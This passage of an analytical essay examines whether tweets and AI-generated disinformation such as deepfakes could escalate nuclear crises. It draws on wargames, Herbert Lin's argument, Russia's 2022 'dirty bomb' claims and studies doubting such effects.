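The King's College London project, which Kwong very likely assisted, took up a question raised by a novel. In Jeffrey Lewis's *The 2020 Commission Report*, North Korea shoots down a South Korean airliner by mistake and South Korea retaliates with missiles. Kim Jong Un misreads a boastful tweet from President Trump as a sign that the United States is trying to destroy his regime, and he launches nuclear weapons. (Kwong and her coauthors adapted the aircraft story for one of their own scenarios, but left out the tweet.)

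The researchers combined data on Twitter use with a wargame to find out whether a tweet could have such an effect. *Twitter Escalation*, from King's College London, describes a workshop in May 2019 with experts from several countries, including Russia and China, and a simulation that month with three groups of master's students. The US Defense Department and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the work.

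The first findings were fairly reassuring. The National Defense University's *Crisis Stability, Escalation, and Social Media* (2019) found that social media was less escalatory than journalists and think tanks often claimed, because people usually interpret a message through what they already believe. CSIS's *Mean Tweets*, an announcement of a talk on the same research, called most tweets "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry little weight because they are easy to make. But it said social media could still cause escalation under certain conditions by affecting how leaders make decisions. These were interim results, and the simulation behind them used students, who may not act as ministers would.

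A year later, Williams and Drew (2020), in *Escalation by Tweet*, put more emphasis on the risks. They argued that officials' tweets can help foreign governments understand American decisions, but can also confuse them and give an adversary reasons to escalate. They compared escalation to a web, where a conflict can take many routes, instead of a ladder that it climbs one step at a time.

Williams (2020), in *Last week’s Twitter hack could have been much, much worse*, described three of these routes:

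- A government can escalate by accident. Trump probably aimed his nickname for Kim, "Little Rocket Man", at Americans, but North Korea would have taken it as a provocation.
- A government can spread disinformation to provoke a reaction. In a conflict with NATO, for example, Russia could post a false story that leads Americans to call for military intervention.
- Hackers or other outsiders can push two governments toward a conflict, for instance by leaking sensitive documents or spreading disinformation.

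Her main example was the crisis that followed the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. Over ten days Trump tweeted more than 181 times, including 69 times about Iran, while Iran's foreign minister tweeted about the crisis only 12 times. On January 3, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tweeted 23 times about talks with allies and the American wish for a peaceful outcome. The next day Trump threatened to strike 52 Iranian sites. The example shows how a government can confuse an adversary by contradicting itself, but it doesn't show how disinformation would affect a crisis.

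Williams recommended that governments agree on rules for social media before a crisis, and that once one begins, leaders stop tweeting individually and communicate only through coordinated official statements. This could also make a forged message from a president easier to spot, unless the forgers had taken over an official account. That worry was realistic, since *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (Axios, 2020) noted that hackers hijacked the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and others on the day the King's report came out.

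Two of the cases in Narang and Williams's "Thermonuclear Twitter?" are closer to disinformation. One is a false alert of a missile attack on Hawaii in 2018, sent in error. The other is a fake order in 2017 for American military families to leave South Korea. Freedman and Williams, in a book on digital information campaigns, wrote that the most dangerous moment in Trump's dispute with Kim came when Trump planned to tweet that the families were leaving. North Korea would probably have seen the tweet as preparation for an attack, and Trump was persuaded not to post it. A convincing fake order could have sent Pyongyang the same signal, at least until Washington denied it.

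### Lin's argument about AI

Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, thinks AI makes such fakes a bigger problem. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026, he pointed out that large language models can produce enormous volumes of new text and, increasingly, images and video. These models also require less skill than older methods, so more people can use them to deceive.

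Lin sees the harm as cumulative. An excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) lists deepfakes, invented eyewitness accounts, synthetic intelligence reports and manipulated satellite data. Analysts have to take each plausible item seriously until they can rule it out. This leaves leaders less time to decide, and people under pressure rely more on their biases. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, reports that Lin uses three hypothetical scenarios to illustrate the danger. Lin's general argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

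**People already use AI to make and spread disinformation.** GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that Iran has used AI-generated content to spread false stories, with help from Russia and China.

AI-made disinformation could plausibly take up analysts' time or mislead them, especially if they work with public sources. Williams noted in the 2023 CSIS collection that intelligence from these sources is increasingly vulnerable to poisoning with false information. But there is no known case in which a flood of fakes delayed or distorted a nuclear warning. Governments with their own satellites and radars can use them to check some claims, and corrupting those systems would be much harder than posting a video.

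**The public reacts and puts pressure on the government.** Some evidence supports this. Freedman and Williams accept that an information campaign can rally people around their leader and make it harder for the leader to back down. In the experiment with British members of parliament and officials, public support also made participants more willing to endorse nuclear use, though only in a hypothetical case.

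**A leader makes a worse decision.** This step has the least support, because no known decision to use or prepare nuclear weapons has depended on a fake. The best-known near miss began instead with a Soviet warning system that mistakenly reported an American attack in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, as *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (QOSHE, 2025) recounts.

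Fakes could still make such an error more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose an officer puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000, and an alarm is 100 times as likely to sound during an attack as at other times. After the alarm the odds are 1 to 100, so the officer will probably assume a fault. If convincing fakes had already raised the officer's estimate to 1 to 100, the same alarm would raise it to even odds. A fake could therefore affect a decision even if nobody gave it as a reason. An officer who knew about the fakes would discount them, but might then discount true reports as well.

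Disinformation is a different risk from AI inside command systems. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) separates a state's own use of AI from an adversary's use of it to deceive decision-makers. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they will keep human control over nuclear use, according to SIPRI (2025), but that does not help if the human in control has been deceived.

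### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

Nuclear disinformation can work without much help from AI. On October 23, 2022, for example, Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his counterparts in France, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. He claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive laced with radioactive material, and blame Russia for it. The Institute for the Study of War (2022) reported that Russian state media repeated the story. Russia's ambassador to the UN then demanded a Security Council meeting. Bunn (2022), in *Russia’s “dirty bomb” disinformation, annotated*, found there was never any evidence for the claim.

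AI may have played some part in the disinformation campaign. Drollette summarizes an article by Polina Sinovets, who argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance. Drollette does not identify any of the deepfakes. The best-documented parts of the campaign were phone calls, a letter and official statements, none of which required AI.

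Few people outside Russia seem to have believed the story, but observers disagreed about its purpose. The Institute for the Study of War thought Shoigu probably wanted to slow or stop Western military aid. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, in an analysis republished by The Moscow Times (2022), raised the possibility that the story was a clumsy attempt to create a pretext for nuclear escalation. Olga Oliker of the International Crisis Group told Time that Moscow might be preparing to escalate, or might only want to spread doubts about Ukraine.

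Sinovets links the campaign to Kherson, where Russia was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops across the Dnipro River. In her view, Putin wanted to frighten Ukraine and its allies out of destroying those forces. The timing fits her account, since DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) cites a Ukrainian military statement of October 21, two days before Shoigu's calls, that Russia was moving units and ammunition to the east bank.

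Fear of nuclear use affected American policy that autumn, but that fear appears to have come mainly from intelligence about the battlefield. The Carnegie Endowment study cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled his troops in Kherson. President Biden spoke of "Armageddon" earlier that October, after hearing this assessment, and American diplomats apparently began warning Moscow of the consequences. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said such fears were partly why Washington hesitated to supply long-range weapons. There is no comparable evidence that the dirty bomb story changed a decision.

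The story could still have done harm, because Western officials who knew it was false could have worried that Russia was preparing an excuse for a nuclear strike. Tools for detecting deepfakes would not have removed that worry, which was about what Russia might do next. The accusations have continued. In February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused France and the United Kingdom of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, which all three countries quickly denied, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026).

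### Reasons for doubt

Freedman and Williams studied state information campaigns in four cases: the India-Pakistan crisis of 2019, the US-Iran crisis of 2020, China's messaging about COVID-19, and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine from 2013 to 2023. They found little evidence that such campaigns influence crises as much as military and economic power do. People are hard to persuade, especially when a message comes from a foreign or anonymous source and contradicts what they already believe. Governments also struggle to predict how an audience will interpret a message. "A tweet alone cannot escalate a crisis," they wrote, though they accepted that a particular message might have an unusually large effect.

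This is good evidence against the idea that a foreign government can easily talk another country's public into a war. It is weaker evidence against Lin's worry about confusion that might last only hours, because a fake can waste an analyst's time without persuading anyone. Foreign propaganda also fails partly because outsiders misjudge their audience, and AI could help them write for it. Campaigns work best at home, but that isn't very reassuring either, since two governments that stir up their own publics could both find it harder to compromise.

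Four cases are also too few to show how likely a rare disaster is. In the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war in one China scenario differed by twenty orders of magnitude. With so much disagreement about escalation in general, nobody can reliably estimate how much deepfakes add to the risk.

Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, agrees that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from real recordings, but argues for better institutional safeguards instead of digital ones. In a nuclear crisis, that could mean officials refuse to act on a recording until they have confirmed it through people and sensors they trust.

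Hotlines between governments are an obvious safeguard of this kind, and participants in all three of Kwong's workshops recommended ways to communicate in a crisis. They also recognized that an adversary might not answer, that fighting could cut the line, and that the two sides might not believe each other. Nor does a hotline ensure that the caller is telling the truth. The ministers who answered Shoigu's calls knew they were speaking to the real Russian defense minister, but what he told them was false. A safeguard therefore has to test the claim as well as the speaker's identity, and leaders have to be willing to wait for the result.

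### What Kwong's survey can add

Any lesson about disinformation drawn from Kwong's 2024 survey is an inference, not her own claim. The arguments she tested made more people unsure than they converted. If false messages work the same way, they may spread more doubt than support for war. That would reduce the public pressure on leaders that some researchers worry about. But a public that doubts everything might also ignore a true warning or denial.

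The survey provides little more evidence on this question. Kwong's respondents saw both sides and no speakers' names, whereas a deepfake usually depends on a familiar face or voice. A closer test would show people a fake during a simulated crisis, correct it a few minutes later, and measure whether their opinions returned to what they were before. Researchers would need to repeat it with officials working against a deadline, since Lin worries most about them.
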